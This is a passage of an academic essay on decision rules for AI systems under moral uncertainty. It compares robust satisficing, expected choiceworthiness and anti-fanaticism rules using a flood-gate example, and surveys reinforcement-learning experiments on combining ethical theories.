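*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of comparison from social choice theory. A level comparison concerns whether one option stands at least as high on one scale as another option does on a different scale. A unit comparison compares the size of a gain on one scale with the size of a gain on another. A zero comparison concerns only whether a score is above, at or below zero.

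Suppose that each theory's scale has its zero at the threshold:

Sₜ(o) = CWₜ(o) − rₜ.

Coverage then depends only on whether Sₜ(o) is negative. Multiplying each theory's scores by a different positive number changes no signs, so it changes no option's coverage. The rule requires comparing the theories' zero points but not their units or levels, so nobody has to say whether 5 points of welfare are worth more than 10 points of priority.

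Robust satisficing does count passing one threshold for as much as passing another. That decides how much say each theory gets, much as "one person, one vote" decides how much power each voter has without measuring how strongly they feel. This reply holds only if the designers set each threshold without considering the others. If they see that B and C tie and then lower the welfare threshold because 5 points looks like a small concession, they have compared the theories' stakes. They could prevent this by having a separate group set each threshold before anyone knows the options.

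Separate groups may differ in how strict they are. To correct this, the designers could choose thresholds so that each theory accepts the same share of a standard set of past decisions, say half of them. This method needs only each theory's own ranking and resembles variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same spread. A believer in strong rights might reply that most of those past decisions really were unacceptable, and that the correction weakens the theory to make it agree with the others as often as they agree with each other.

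### Fixed thresholds or regret limits

*Satisficing and substantive values* separates two meanings of "good enough". In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed threshold. In comparative satisficing, which includes regret limits, an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about.

The two standards require different things when circumstances are very bad or very good. If things will stay far below the absolute threshold whatever the agent does, absolute-level satisficing requires the agent to do everything possible, while comparative satisficing requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If things are already above the threshold, absolute-level satisficing requires nothing more, but comparative satisficing still requires some improvement.

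Coverage handles very bad circumstances worse than absolute-level satisficing does, because it records only that every option failed. If a heavier storm lowers every welfare score in the variant by 60, the gaps between the options stay the same, but no option reaches 50. C loses the support of welfare, and B wins by two theories to one. If a lighter storm raises every welfare score by 60, all four options pass, and B wins by three to two. Welfare ranks C above B in all three storms but affects the choice between them only in the original one. With a regret limit of 35, B and C would tie in all three, because regret depends only on the gaps.

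This is an advantage of regret limits, but a single option that the system would never choose can still affect the result. For example, we could keep the limit of 35 in the original case and add option E, which sends the whole flood into the valley at once. Option E scores 110 on welfare and zero on both rights and priority.

| Option | Welfare regret without E | Welfare regret with E | Rights regret | Priority regret | Passes without E | Passes with E |
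|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 80 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 0 | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 100 | 110 | 10 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| E | – | 0 | 90 | 75 | – | 1 |

E is not chosen, yet it leaves B and C tied. This violates Sen's condition on removing options, known as alpha. If f(S) is the set of options that a rule permits from a menu S, alpha requires that

if x is in f(S), and x is also in a smaller menu S′ taken from S, then x is in f(S′).

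The rule permits B and C when E is on the menu, but only B when E is removed, even though C is still available. C was therefore permissible only because the system had generated E, an option it would never take.

C passes under the same two theories whether or not E is available. With only one theory, a regret limit can't violate alpha, because removing an option never raises the regret of those that remain. The violation comes from counting passes across theories. Removing E lets B pass on welfare again, so B now passes under more theories than C.

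Regret limits can be defended on the ground that moral verdicts depend on the alternatives. *Accounting for Context* describes a self-driving car in a tunnel that is no longer required to swerve hard if it can scrape along the wall instead. Similarly, flooding ten homes may be acceptable only if there was no way to flood none. These are good reasons for a single theory to consider all the options, but weaker reasons for letting E count against B, because E was never a serious alternative. The designers could try to measure regret only against acceptable options, but that is circular, since regret determines which options are acceptable.

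Fixed thresholds satisfy alpha, and Mogensen and Thorstad give a second argument for them, based on catastrophe. Suppose a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable, and people discovered that it was too late to prevent it. Every policy would have the same result, so none would have any regret, but people would not hesitate to call the event a catastrophe. They would call it that because of how bad it is, rather than how much better they could have done.

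Lempert, Popper and Bankes favoured regret because it protects decision makers from looking foolish in hindsight. After a flood, a public inquiry would ask what else the operators could have done, but it would be odd to criticise them for not sending the whole flood into the valley.

Planners sometimes divide regret by the performance of the best plan. The resulting percentage is meaningful only for theories with a natural zero, which many ethical theories lack. In the flood-gate table, B scores 30 points below the best welfare score of 100, a shortfall of 30 per cent. Adding 1,000 to every welfare score leaves the theory unchanged, but the shortfall becomes 30 out of 1,100, or less than 3 per cent.

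The designers can keep most of the advantages of regret by measuring from a benchmark that is always available. For example, they could set the welfare threshold at 50 points above the score for leaving the gates alone (D). In the heavier storm D scores −60, so the threshold drops to −10, and the same options pass as in the ordinary storm. Adding E has no effect. However, the threshold now depends on where the gates happen to rest, which is open to dispute.

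### Needlessly worse options

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the view that an outcome need only be good enough. All of them permit an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose the gates are moving by themselves towards a setting that scores 100 on welfare, and an operator stops them at one that scores 60 because 60 is enough. Michael Slote's version permits this. Weber thinks such results refute it, because it lets the agent pass over an option that is both better and less burdensome.

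Robust satisficing can avoid most such results by treating the greatest coverage as necessary but not sufficient, and applying its tie-break to the options that have it. But the tie-break is slightly too weak, because it discards an option only if another is better under every theory. For example, a version of B that also floods an empty school for no reason might score 55 on welfare instead of 70, and the same as B on rights and priority. It still passes all three thresholds, and the tie-break keeps it because it is worse than B under only one theory. The designers should discard an option whenever another is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. The better option passes every threshold that the discarded one passes, so this change doesn't reduce coverage.

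A harder case is a version of B that scores 55 on welfare and 61 on rights, which the stricter tie-break can't rule out even though it gives up 15 points of welfare for one point of rights. According to Weber, Joe Slater found the same difficulty in Chappell's view, which forbids choosing an outcome when a better one would be no more burdensome. If even the slightest extra burden counts, someone who has no duty to enter a burning building may go in and save two people instead of three because they dislike the third. If slight burdens don't count, a donor who is giving far more than duty requires is forbidden to choose the second-best charity, even if it fights the disease that their mother spent her career on.

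In the flood gates case, the judgment that "a single point of rights is not worth 15 points of welfare" is a comparison between theories. Without such comparisons, robust satisficing can avoid options that are worse on one theory and no better on any other, but it can't avoid options that are much worse on one theory and only slightly better on another.

### The size of a failure

Coverage also doesn't measure how badly an option fails, which is a larger version of the same problem. Suppose that in the variant B scores −10,000 on welfare instead of 45, perhaps because spreading the water would burst a dam. B and C each still satisfy two of the three theories. Neither is worse than the other under every theory, because B scores higher than C for the worst off, 75 to 40. The system may therefore choose B, which is disastrous under welfare, over C, which misses the priority threshold by 10 points.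 The example stretches the priority theory, since a burst dam would normally lower B's priority score too.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness would avoid this even if the credence in welfare were very low. If a point is worth the same in every column and the remaining credence is split evenly between rights and priority, C beats B when the credence in welfare is above about 1 in 4,000.

The same sensitivity causes the opposite problem. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.99 in welfare and 0.005 in each of the other two theories. On the original scores, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 99.2 and B has 70.0, so the system floods the valley. If A scores −10,000 on rights instead of 10, its total falls to 49.1 and the system spreads the water, even though its credence in rights is only half a per cent. If A scored −1,000,000 on rights, a credence of about 3 in 100,000 in each of the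 other two theories would be enough to change the choice.

Some people won't regret that change, since flooding people's homes without asking them is a serious wrong. But the arithmetic would be the same for a theory that treats interfering with rivers as a serious wrong.

### Which rules avoid fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot in a burning residential building. A collapsed person is in the room on the right. Four residents may be behind a closed door on the left, and the robot puts the chance that they are at home at 50 per cent. It can attend to only one room. Utilitarianism scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A theory of duties, on which the robot must save a person it can see dying, scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. If the robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, the expected choiceworthiness is −100.99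 for the left room and −11.98 for the right. The robot therefore chooses the right room, even though it is almost sure of utilitarianism, which favours the left.

They then call a rule "k-fanatical" if, for any initial set of theories and options, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the final ranking of the options, even though the original theories would have produced a different one. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k below one half, however small. The requirement that this be possible for any initial set matters because a theory with little credence may properly break a tie between two others.

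They prove the following results:

- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. A new theory with a credence of 0.001 takes control if its gaps between options are more than 999 times as large as those the other theories produce on average.
- Maximin is also Pascalian, since it ignores credences altogether.
- The k-trimmed highest mean is not fanatical for credences up to k, but it is for anything larger. For each option, this rule drops the theories with the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, does the same at the top, and averages the rest.
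- The highest median is not fanatical at all. It scores each option at the point where no more than half the credence lies above and no more than half below.

They do not examine robust satisficing, but their definition is easy to apply to it. If every theory gets an equal vote, the rule is Pascalian. A thousand new theories that share a credence of one in a million will outvote the original three because of their number, not the stakes they assign. If votes are weighted by credence, the rule is not fanatical for any k below one half. When a single theory accepts one option and rejects another, adding new theories with less than half the credence cannot reverse that result.

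Avoiding fanaticism means giving large stakes less weight. Szabo and colleagues point out that if one theory has more than half the credence, the highest-median rule depends only on that theory. With credences of 0.6 in welfare and 0.2 in each of the others, the rule selects flooding the valley. Weighted coverage does better here. A has a coverage of 0.6, B of 1 and C of 0.8, so the theories with less credence still affect the choice among the options that welfare accepts.

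The next table applies the rules to the two cases with a score of −10,000, assuming that a point is worth the same in every column. Every rule except robust satisficing needs an assumption of this kind.

| Rule | B scores −10,000 on welfare, equal credences | A scores −10,000 on rights, credences 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | C | B |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | C | A |
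| Highest median | B | A |
| Robust satisficing | B or C | B |

A disaster under a theory with a credence of one third affects the trimmed mean, but a disaster under a theory with a credence of half a per cent does not. Szabo and colleagues lean towards a compromise of this sort, with moderate trimming. Designers would have to choose the threshold k, and a theory whose credence rose from just below k to just above it could go from having no influence on the decision to determining it completely.

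### The reply to the charge of fanaticism

MacAskill and colleagues consider an even more extreme case, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, which favours lying by 9.99 units, and has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means a score of minus infinity, Doug should let the ten people die.

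MacAskill and colleagues reject two ways out that Jacob Ross had suggested. The first is to accept the conclusion. They reject this because Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the ten. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and the rule can't choose between them. The second is to give absolutist theories no credence, or an infinitely small one. They think this is overconfident, given that philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe apparently held such views.

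Their main reply is that standard decision theory faces the same problem, since nobody should give zero credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. They admit that nobody has yet found a wholly satisfactory solution.

They also suggest two ways to compare the theories. If an absolutist theory only ranks options, without measuring how much worse a lie is, Doug could use the Borda rule. Or he could divide his credence between two ways of putting the theories on a common scale. In the first, the theories agree about the importance of saving a life, which makes the lie infinitely worse. In the second, the theories agree about the importance of a lie, which makes the lives infinitely more important to the utilitarian than to the absolutist. Doug should then lie if his credence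 in the second version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

The main reply is a fair defence of the analogy between moral and factual doubt, but it is little use to designers, who need a rule that works before decision theorists have finished their work. The two suggestions also don't cover a theory that measures everything and gives A a finite score of −10,000. In that case, the designers could only say that they doubt the exchange rate, and then put numbers on that doubt.

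### A floor as well as a threshold

Perhaps robust satisficing needs a second threshold for each theory, a floor that marks catastrophe and sits well below the threshold for acceptability. The system would first discard every option that falls below any theory's floor, then choose the remaining option with the greatest coverage. If every option fell below at least one floor, the system would keep those that fall below the fewest floors and choose the one with the greatest coverage. Mogensen and Thorstad's argument about catastrophe supports a fixed floor like this, though they propose only one threshold.

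With a welfare floor of −1,000, the system discards B when B scores −10,000 and chooses C. When B scores 45, the system keeps it, and B and C still tie. Setting the floor requires judging that −10,000 is catastrophic by the standards of welfare, but it doesn't require an exchange rate. Because the floors are fixed, the rule still satisfies alpha.

But a floor gives each theory a veto, which allows a new form of fanaticism. If a theory with a credence of one in a million put every use of the gates below its floor, the system could never use them. The designers could prevent this by granting a floor only to theories above some minimum credence, but that requires credences. They could instead define the floor by events, such as more than a thousand deaths. I have found no list of such events that supporters of every theory would accept in full, but supporters of very different theories can agree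 that mass death belongs on it, which is far easier than agreeing on what is good enough.

Risk causes the same problem for floors as for absolute prohibitions. If a floor rules out every option with any chance of a thousand deaths, the system may have no options left in a bad storm, so the designers have to set a limit on that probability.

Between the floor and the threshold, the rule still ignores how badly an option fails. A welfare score of −999 counts the same as 49, but −1,001 rules the option out. More cutoffs would make the steps smaller, but each would require a decision about how a bad failure under one theory compares with milder failures under several others. Even a single floor and threshold for each theory require such a decision, since the system will reject an option that breaches one floor in favour of one that misses two thresholds. With enough cutoffs, these decisions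 would amount to the exchange rates between theories that the designers could not find.

Setting one floor, limited to events that nearly everyone regards as catastrophic, seems worth the comparison it requires, because a system without one may treat a burst dam as no worse than a near miss.

To find out how often the extra line matters, operators could take several hundred past gate decisions, have supporters of each theory score the options, and count how often the option with the greatest coverage would have fallen below a floor. If it almost never did, plain coverage would lose little by ignoring stakes. Operators could also move each threshold across the range its supporters dispute, double and halve each exchange rate, and compare how often each kind of change alters the choice.

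Such a study could not show whether B's 10,055-point loss to C under welfare is larger than its 35-point gain under priority. MacAskill and colleagues think such questions can have answers. If they are right, designers should use even a rough exchange rate, because ignoring it will sometimes mean accepting a great loss to avoid a small one. If they are wrong, the only facts about stakes are those within each theory, and a floor already takes the most important of them into account.

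## Single choices, sequences of choices and plans that adapt

So far the flood-gate system has faced a single storm. A real system would make hundreds of decisions, and a rule that looks sound for each decision can still produce a total that is needlessly bad under every ethical theory on the list. Suppose a system recognises two theories and sets both thresholds at 0. It first chooses whether to do act X, and later whether to do act Y. Scores add up within each theory.

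| Plan | First theory | Second theory | Theories satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do X only | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Do Y only | −1 | 10 | 1 |
| Do both | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Under robust satisficing, a system that considers X alone declines it, because X satisfies one theory and declining satisfies both. It declines Y for the same reason and ends with 0 under each theory, when doing both would have given it 9. All three versions of the overlap rule also lead it to do nothing. If the system instead compares the four plans, doing both ties with doing neither, and the tie-break selects doing both because it is better under both theories. Two parties in a legislature make this kind of bargain when each votes for a bill it mildly dislikes in return for one it badly wants.

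If designers try to get the same result by lowering both thresholds to −1, so that X and Y each pass singly, any act that loses one unit under a theory becomes acceptable under that theory, however often the system repeats it. A hundred acts that each score +0.01 under the first theory and −1 under the second pass one at a time, and together they score +1 and −100. The tie-break doesn't exclude them, since each is slightly better than declining under the first theory. The rule can even permit a series of acts that adds up to a loss under both theories. Fifty acts that score +0.5 and −1 and fifty that score −1 and +0.5 total −25 under each.

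### When a good result can make up for a bad one

Theories can also agree on a plan when they agree on no single decision. In the variant of the flood-gate case, spreading the water (B) scores 45 on welfare, 60 on rights and 75 on priority, and flooding only the consenting owners' land (C) scores 55, 90 and 40. With thresholds of 50, B fails on welfare and C fails on priority. If the system uses C in three storms out of five and B in the other two, its average scores are 51, 78 and 54, which pass on all three theories. Any share of C between a half and five sevenths also works. An overlap rule would therefore permit this plan for a decade, even though it permits no option in a single storm.

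Averaging can hide losses that fall on the same people every time. C is below the priority threshold because the water it cannot hold reaches poor districts. If B's storms spare the districts that C's storms hit, the people there get something back. Otherwise, they lose every time, and the average doesn't show it. Some moral theories rule out averaging altogether. If the −1 in the first example stands for a broken promise, someone who believes in a duty to keep promises won't accept that a large benefit elsewhere makes up for it.

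Running totals could also let the system offset a terrible decision with earlier surpluses. If it scored ten points above a threshold in each of a hundred storms, it could then make one decision that fell a thousand points short and still meet the threshold for the total. So designers should ask the supporters of each theory which losses later gains can offset, and apply any floor for catastrophes to each decision as well as to the total.

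### Losing by every standard

A system that cannot weigh its theories against each other will often neither prefer one of two options overall nor find them equally good. Hare (2010) points out in *Take the sugar* that this attitude can survive a small improvement to one option. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give the example of someone who can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. Saving the father and getting the counselling is better than saving him without it, but the counselling doesn't settle whom to save. Similarly, adding a point to each of C's scores in the variant makes C better than it was, but it still ties with B.

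Such agents can lose money through a series of trades, a problem philosophers call a money pump. In the example Bales and colleagues describe, an agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, a slightly better version of B. It swaps A for B, pays ten cents to trade B for B+, and swaps B+ for A. It is then ten cents poorer and can start again.

The flood-gate system could do this to itself without a swindler. Suppose it draws lots between B and C, sets the gates for B, and reconsiders every hour. Each change wastes time and takes one point off every score. B and C still tie, so the system may switch to C and then back to B repeatedly. After six changes it has B with scores of 39, 54 and 69, six points lower under every theory than if it had kept its first setting. The losses stop there because a seventh change would bring C below the welfare threshold and break the tie. The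 system never has to switch, but if it breaks ties at random, it eventually will.

Hare's own puzzle concerns a single choice. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets item A and which gets item B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. You have no preference between the items, even if a dollar is added to either one. Must you take the right-hand box? The dollar is a reason to take it, and you know of no reason to take the other. But if you could look inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. Hare develops two extensions of decision theory, one for each answer.

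Bales and colleagues think you may take either box. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an act if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the alternatives'. They also question whether the dollar counts as a reason here, since you would get it only by giving up something else you value greatly.

Their answer is plausible for a single choice but much less so for a policy. Suppose you play a thousand times. If you always take the left-hand box, you end up with about 500 of each item, and you would also have had about 500 of each if you had always taken the right-hand box. The two collections typically differ by only about 25 items, and the right-hand one comes with a thousand dollars. That is about $40 for each item that differs, compared with one dollar in the single choice. Someone who is still ambivalent when offered an extra dollar may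 well not be when offered $40. An AI system that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times should therefore take the dollar each time, even if a person who faces the choice once need not.

### Memory, plans and tie-breaks

An agent can guard against money pumps by remembering which options it has turned down. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay written for AI safety researchers, proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. At the flood gates, the system turned down C when it drew lots. An hour later, C is a point worse under every theory than it was then, so the system does not switch to C.

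The essay also shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which choices are coming and plans for them. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The policy could then force the agent to take a worse option only by ruling out B for being worse than A and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have had no reason to give up A.

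During a storm, the system doesn't know in advance what choices it will face. Suppose it has moved from B to C, and a bank on the owners' land gives way, so that C now scores 30, 55 and 20. Returning to B would give 43, 58 and 73, which is better under every theory. A strict rule against accepting anything worse than the original B would forbid the return and keep the water where it is. The essay's answer is that an agent without foreknowledge can blame its losses on ignorance instead of its preferences. That is true and matters for a theory of rationality, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the people behind the bank.

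Remembering past choices also doesn't ensure that a system finds good packages. A system that declines X and then Y has turned down two single acts, neither of which is better than doing nothing under both theories. To get the 9 points, it has to look ahead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule for this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any plan that is still available and acceptable, unless another such plan strictly dominated it at an earlier stage. The paper proves that an agent who reasons backwards from the last choice with this rule is invulnerable to sure losses, even under uncertainty.

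Some philosophers doubt that a past plan can give anyone a reason to act. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, examines a puzzle from Brian Hedden in which you can't compare a safari with a diving holiday. On Monday you put $50 with one of the two sets of tickets, and on Tuesday you choose which set to take. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the diving holiday, you lose $50 that you could have kept by putting it with the diving tickets. Yet on Tuesday you don't prefer the safari with the money to the diving holiday without it. Adam Elga objects that if your preferences on Tuesday are the same, it should make no difference whether you made a plan on Monday.

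Seamus Bradley replies that when your preferences leave several options open, you still have to pick one, and some ways of picking are more rational than others. On his view, Monday's choice commits you to picking consistently later, and you lose nothing by keeping that commitment because your preferences don't favour any of the open options over the others. He compares this to exercise, where you may have no strong reason to go today but a good reason to have a policy of going.

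This seems the best model for an AI system. An earlier choice would only break ties, so the system would return to B when the bank gave way. Elga's objection also has less force against designers than against a traveller on a Tuesday morning, because designers choose the whole policy before any of the decisions arise. But they have to make sure that all copies of the system share a memory of past choices. If a thousand copies each remember only their own choices, one can undo what another has done, and together they can produce a result that is worse by every standard, even though each copy is consistent.

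### Changing credences and exchange rates

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer for X and Y whether the system considers them separately or together, as long as the weights stay fixed. Let p be the credence in the first theory, and suppose the theories share a unit. X is then worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, and Y is worth 10 − 11p. The system does both acts whenever p is between 1/11 and 10/11.

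The guarantee fails if the credence p changes. At a credence of 0.95, the system declines Y, which is worth −0.45. If its credence falls to 0.05 before X comes up, it declines X for the same reason and ends with nothing. This is not irrational if the credence fell because of a good argument that nobody could have foreseen. It is a fault if the credence shifts predictably with the setting, as it does for Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot.

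Exchange rates between theories can also change from one choice to the next, as in variance voting, which recalculates them for every menu of options. Suppose a system gives two theories a credence of one half each, and can either decline or do act V, which scores +1 under the first theory and −10 under the second. If the menu also contains an option that scores 0 and −100, the second theory's scores are so widely spread that V's loss carries less weight than its gain, and the system does V. If the next menu swaps the two theories' scores, the system does W, which scores −10 and +1. It ends with −9 under both theories, although its credences never changed. Designers can prevent this by fixing the rates in advance from a standard set of decisions.

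Over a long series of decisions, any system that reliably avoids such losses has to trade the theories off at a roughly constant rate. If it accepts an act that scores +1 on one theory and −3 on another but declines one that scores +1 and −2, it could have had the same gain and given up less. Robust satisficing also needs a steady rate once the system compares whole plans, though the system can start without one and set it through its early choices. This is a real concession, because the policy's attraction was that it did without exchange rates. But the rate only has to be steady. Designers don't have to believe that it measures what the theories' units are really worth, and they can revise it between flood seasons.

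### A century of changing values

Steadiness has its own drawback when values change. The Dutch engineers who dammed the Zuiderzee put affordable safety first, and a plan that applied those values of 1920 with perfect consistency would have closed every estuary. Planners departed from that view with the movable barriers in the Eastern Scheldt, and they did so again after the near floods of 1993 and 1995, when, as Taebi and colleagues describe, they came to prefer giving the rivers more room over massively strengthening the embankments. Ecology now counts for at least as much as safety.

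This evolutionary uncertainty is one of four kinds of normative uncertainty that Taebi and colleagues distinguish. Their example of theoretical uncertainty comes from Vietnam's Mekong Delta. Rice farmers behind high dikes there grow three crops a year, while those behind lower dikes grow two because floodwater covers their fields from late August. A government that wants the largest harvest will support the three-crop farmers, who are already richer, while one that gives priority to the worse off will find other income for the two-crop farmers.

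Conceptual uncertainty arises when people interpret or rank the same values differently. Dutch civil engineers and ecologists agree that cost, safety and the environment all matter, but disagree about how to balance them. The last kind is epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the rate at which economists discount future benefits. A benefit of 100 a century from now is worth about 25 today at Nicholas Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent, and less than 0.5 at William Nordhaus's rate of 5.5 per cent.

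For uncertainty that unfolds over time, Taebi and colleagues recommend adaptive planning. In one version, planners begin with only the steps that are urgent and that they won't regret whatever happens, and postpone the rest. They choose signs to monitor, set a trigger value for each, and decide in advance how they will respond when a sign reaches its trigger. They announce the signs, triggers and responses with the plan. A review every five years is different because it happens on a fixed date, whether or not anything has changed.

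The operators of the flood gates could rent land for overflow one year at a time instead of digging a permanent channel. They might monitor the share of landowners who renew. If more than a fifth withdrew, the operators would put up temporary barriers around the poorest districts before the next season, as they had said they would.

### What could serve as a signpost in ethics

An adaptive plan can respond to a gauge that shows a river rising faster than expected, but no instrument can show that the rights theory is true. Taebi and colleagues warn that more research can even make controversies worse when people disagree about values. To help with ethics, adaptive planning therefore needs other signs of when to change a plan.

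The system's own record is the easiest to use. For each theory, the system can keep a running total, in that theory's units, of how far its decisions have fallen short of the threshold. If it always chooses B in the variant, the welfare shortfall grows by 5 points a storm. The operators could decide beforehand that when any total reaches 25, the system breaks ties in favour of the option that does better under that theory, so it would switch to C after five storms. The same rule would respond to the hundred one-unit losses long before the hundredth, if it measured them from zero rather than from the lowered threshold of −1. The rule doesn't require anyone to learn anything about ethics, but it also can't reveal that a theory is mistaken or missing from the list.

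New arguments can do that, for example by showing that a theory has an implication its supporters can't accept, or that two theories on the list are really the same. But an argument has no natural trigger value, and persuasive arguments for bad conclusions are easy to produce, especially for someone with a stake in which land is kept dry. A new argument should therefore lead to a review by people who have time to look for flaws in it, and should never change the thresholds during a storm.

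Public deliberation is slower but more informative. Taebi and colleagues suggest basing it on wide reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. Participants move back and forth between their judgements about particular cases, the principles that seem to lie behind those judgements, and general ethical theories, adjusting each in light of the others. Researchers would identify these judgements by interviewing the people involved and studying the public debate. Taebi has called the method "certainly no panacea for resolving moral conflicts", but it can at least show where people disagree.

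It is less clear what a change of opinion proves. The Dutch may have understood something about estuaries that their grandparents missed, or they may have been able to care about estuaries because their grandparents' dams had made them safe and prosperous. If the theories on the system's list represent the people who hold them, the explanation hardly matters, and the plan should change with public opinion. If the theories are rival candidates for the truth, designers need some reason to think the later opinion is better informed, for example that people formed it after hearing from the fishing villages.

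Complaints from those affected arrive soonest. They can show that the system has its facts wrong or has ignored something, such as whether anyone warned the residents. The kind of complaint is a better trigger for review than the number, because well-organised landowners complain more than tenants do, and wild animals and future generations don't complain at all. After many letters about a known harm, another adds little, but a single letter describing a harm that no theory on the list takes into account is a good reason to review the list.

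### The cost of keeping options open

Flexibility is expensive, as the Dutch found in the Eastern Scheldt. Some experts argue that the usual cost comparisons are biased against flexible designs, because embankments commit later generations to building more embankments. They say planners should add a charge for this commitment to the price of embankments.

Suppose a dam costs 100 and a movable barrier 180, and that replacing the dam if the public turns against it would cost another 200. The barrier is then cheaper on average if the chance of the public turning against the dam is above 80/200, or 40 per cent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but planners may be able to agree on whether it is above or below 40 per cent. Counting harm that money can't repair, such as the loss of the estuary, would lower this threshold, while counting the risk to people during construction of the more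 complicated barrier would raise it.

Whether a step is reversible also depends on the ethical theory. Suppose the operators propose to flood the valley without consent (A) for one trial season, and to pay for all the damage if they decide not to continue. Under the welfare theory, full compensation undoes most of the harm. Under the rights theory, the operators wrong the residents whatever they pay afterwards, so the trial is not reversible.

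## What experiments with AI systems show

The flood-gate table gives the system its theories, scores and thresholds, but a working system would have to get them from its designers, other people or its own training, and each source can introduce errors. No published experiment appears to compare robust satisficing, maximising expected choiceworthiness and an overlap rule directly. Most systems that researchers have built and tested maximise expected choiceworthiness or use a substitute for it, while thresholds appear mainly in proposals.

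### Agents trained on more than one theory

In *Implementation of moral uncertainty in intelligent machines* (2017), Kyle Bogosian proposed building expected choiceworthiness into machines. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki report two of Bogosian's reasons in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023): moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and any single theory is unlikely to be right when opinion is so divided. Bogosian's machine would combine theories much as MacAskill and colleagues do. One suggested source of credences was the share of philosophers who endorse each theory. Bogosian offered no working algorithm and ran no experiments.

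Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built and tested agents of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score for each ethical theory. Their agents moved around small grids representing versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In the basic version, the agent can reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. In the second version, the side track holds two people, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The third adds a guard whom the agent must deceive to get to the man, and the fourth adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

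Philosophers usually apply ethical theories to whole options, but an AI agent takes many small steps, and a step towards a switch is neither right nor wrong by itself. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore scored each step, under each theory, by the total choiceworthiness expected to follow from it. Because the agent would follow a compromise between the theories, they calculated these scores from the later steps that the compromise selected. A standard learning method would have calculated each theory's scores as if that theory controlled every later step.

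Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory its own learning program and an equal budget of votes. At every step, each program votes for or against each action, drawing on its budget. The agent weights each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Like a moral parliament, this method needs credences but no exchange rate between theories.

In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the main track. Each program spent its whole budget on the action it rated highest, so the votes did not reflect the stakes. The result improved somewhat when the agent faced two dilemmas with a single voting budget and did not know how serious the second would be. The programs then saved votes if the first dilemma was minor.

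The version with the large man tests whether a method can find a compromise. These are its scores, where X is the number of people on the main track:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Theory of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

The agent using Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley. It pushed the man if utilitarianism had the higher credence and did nothing if the theory of duties did. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without information about their opponents' theories, the agent occasionally chose the compromise of diverting the trolley.

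Suppose that, in this table, there are ten people on the main track and the theories' scores share a unit. Diverting the trolley then has the highest expected choiceworthiness when the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.11 and 0.75. With thresholds of −2 for utilitarianism and −1 for the theory of duties, robust satisficing also selects diverting the trolley, as does a rule that requires the action to be acceptable under every theory. A rule that permits an action only if it improves on doing nothing under every theory would leave the ten people to be hit, because inaction scores highest under the theory of duties.

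### Variance voting in a sequence of decisions

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method adapts variance voting to a series of choices. In situation s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

sum over theories i of Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) ÷ σᵢ.

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness that the theory expects to follow from the action, and μᵢ(s) is the average of those totals over the available actions. The variance σᵢ² is an average over all the situations the agent meets. (The full formula adds a tiny constant so that a theory indifferent between all actions causes no division by zero.)

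Averaging over situations lets variance voting take account of the stakes. If the agent measured spread over only the options at hand, any theory that preferred one of two actions would score them +1 and −1, whether one life or a thousand depended on the choice. The theory with the higher credence would then win every two-way choice, as it did under Nash voting. With averaging, variance voting responded to the number of people on the track, and it also diverted the trolley in the version with the large man when the credences were fairly close. This is a practical argument for Bogosian's proposal to measure spread over a representative set of actions rather than only those currently available.

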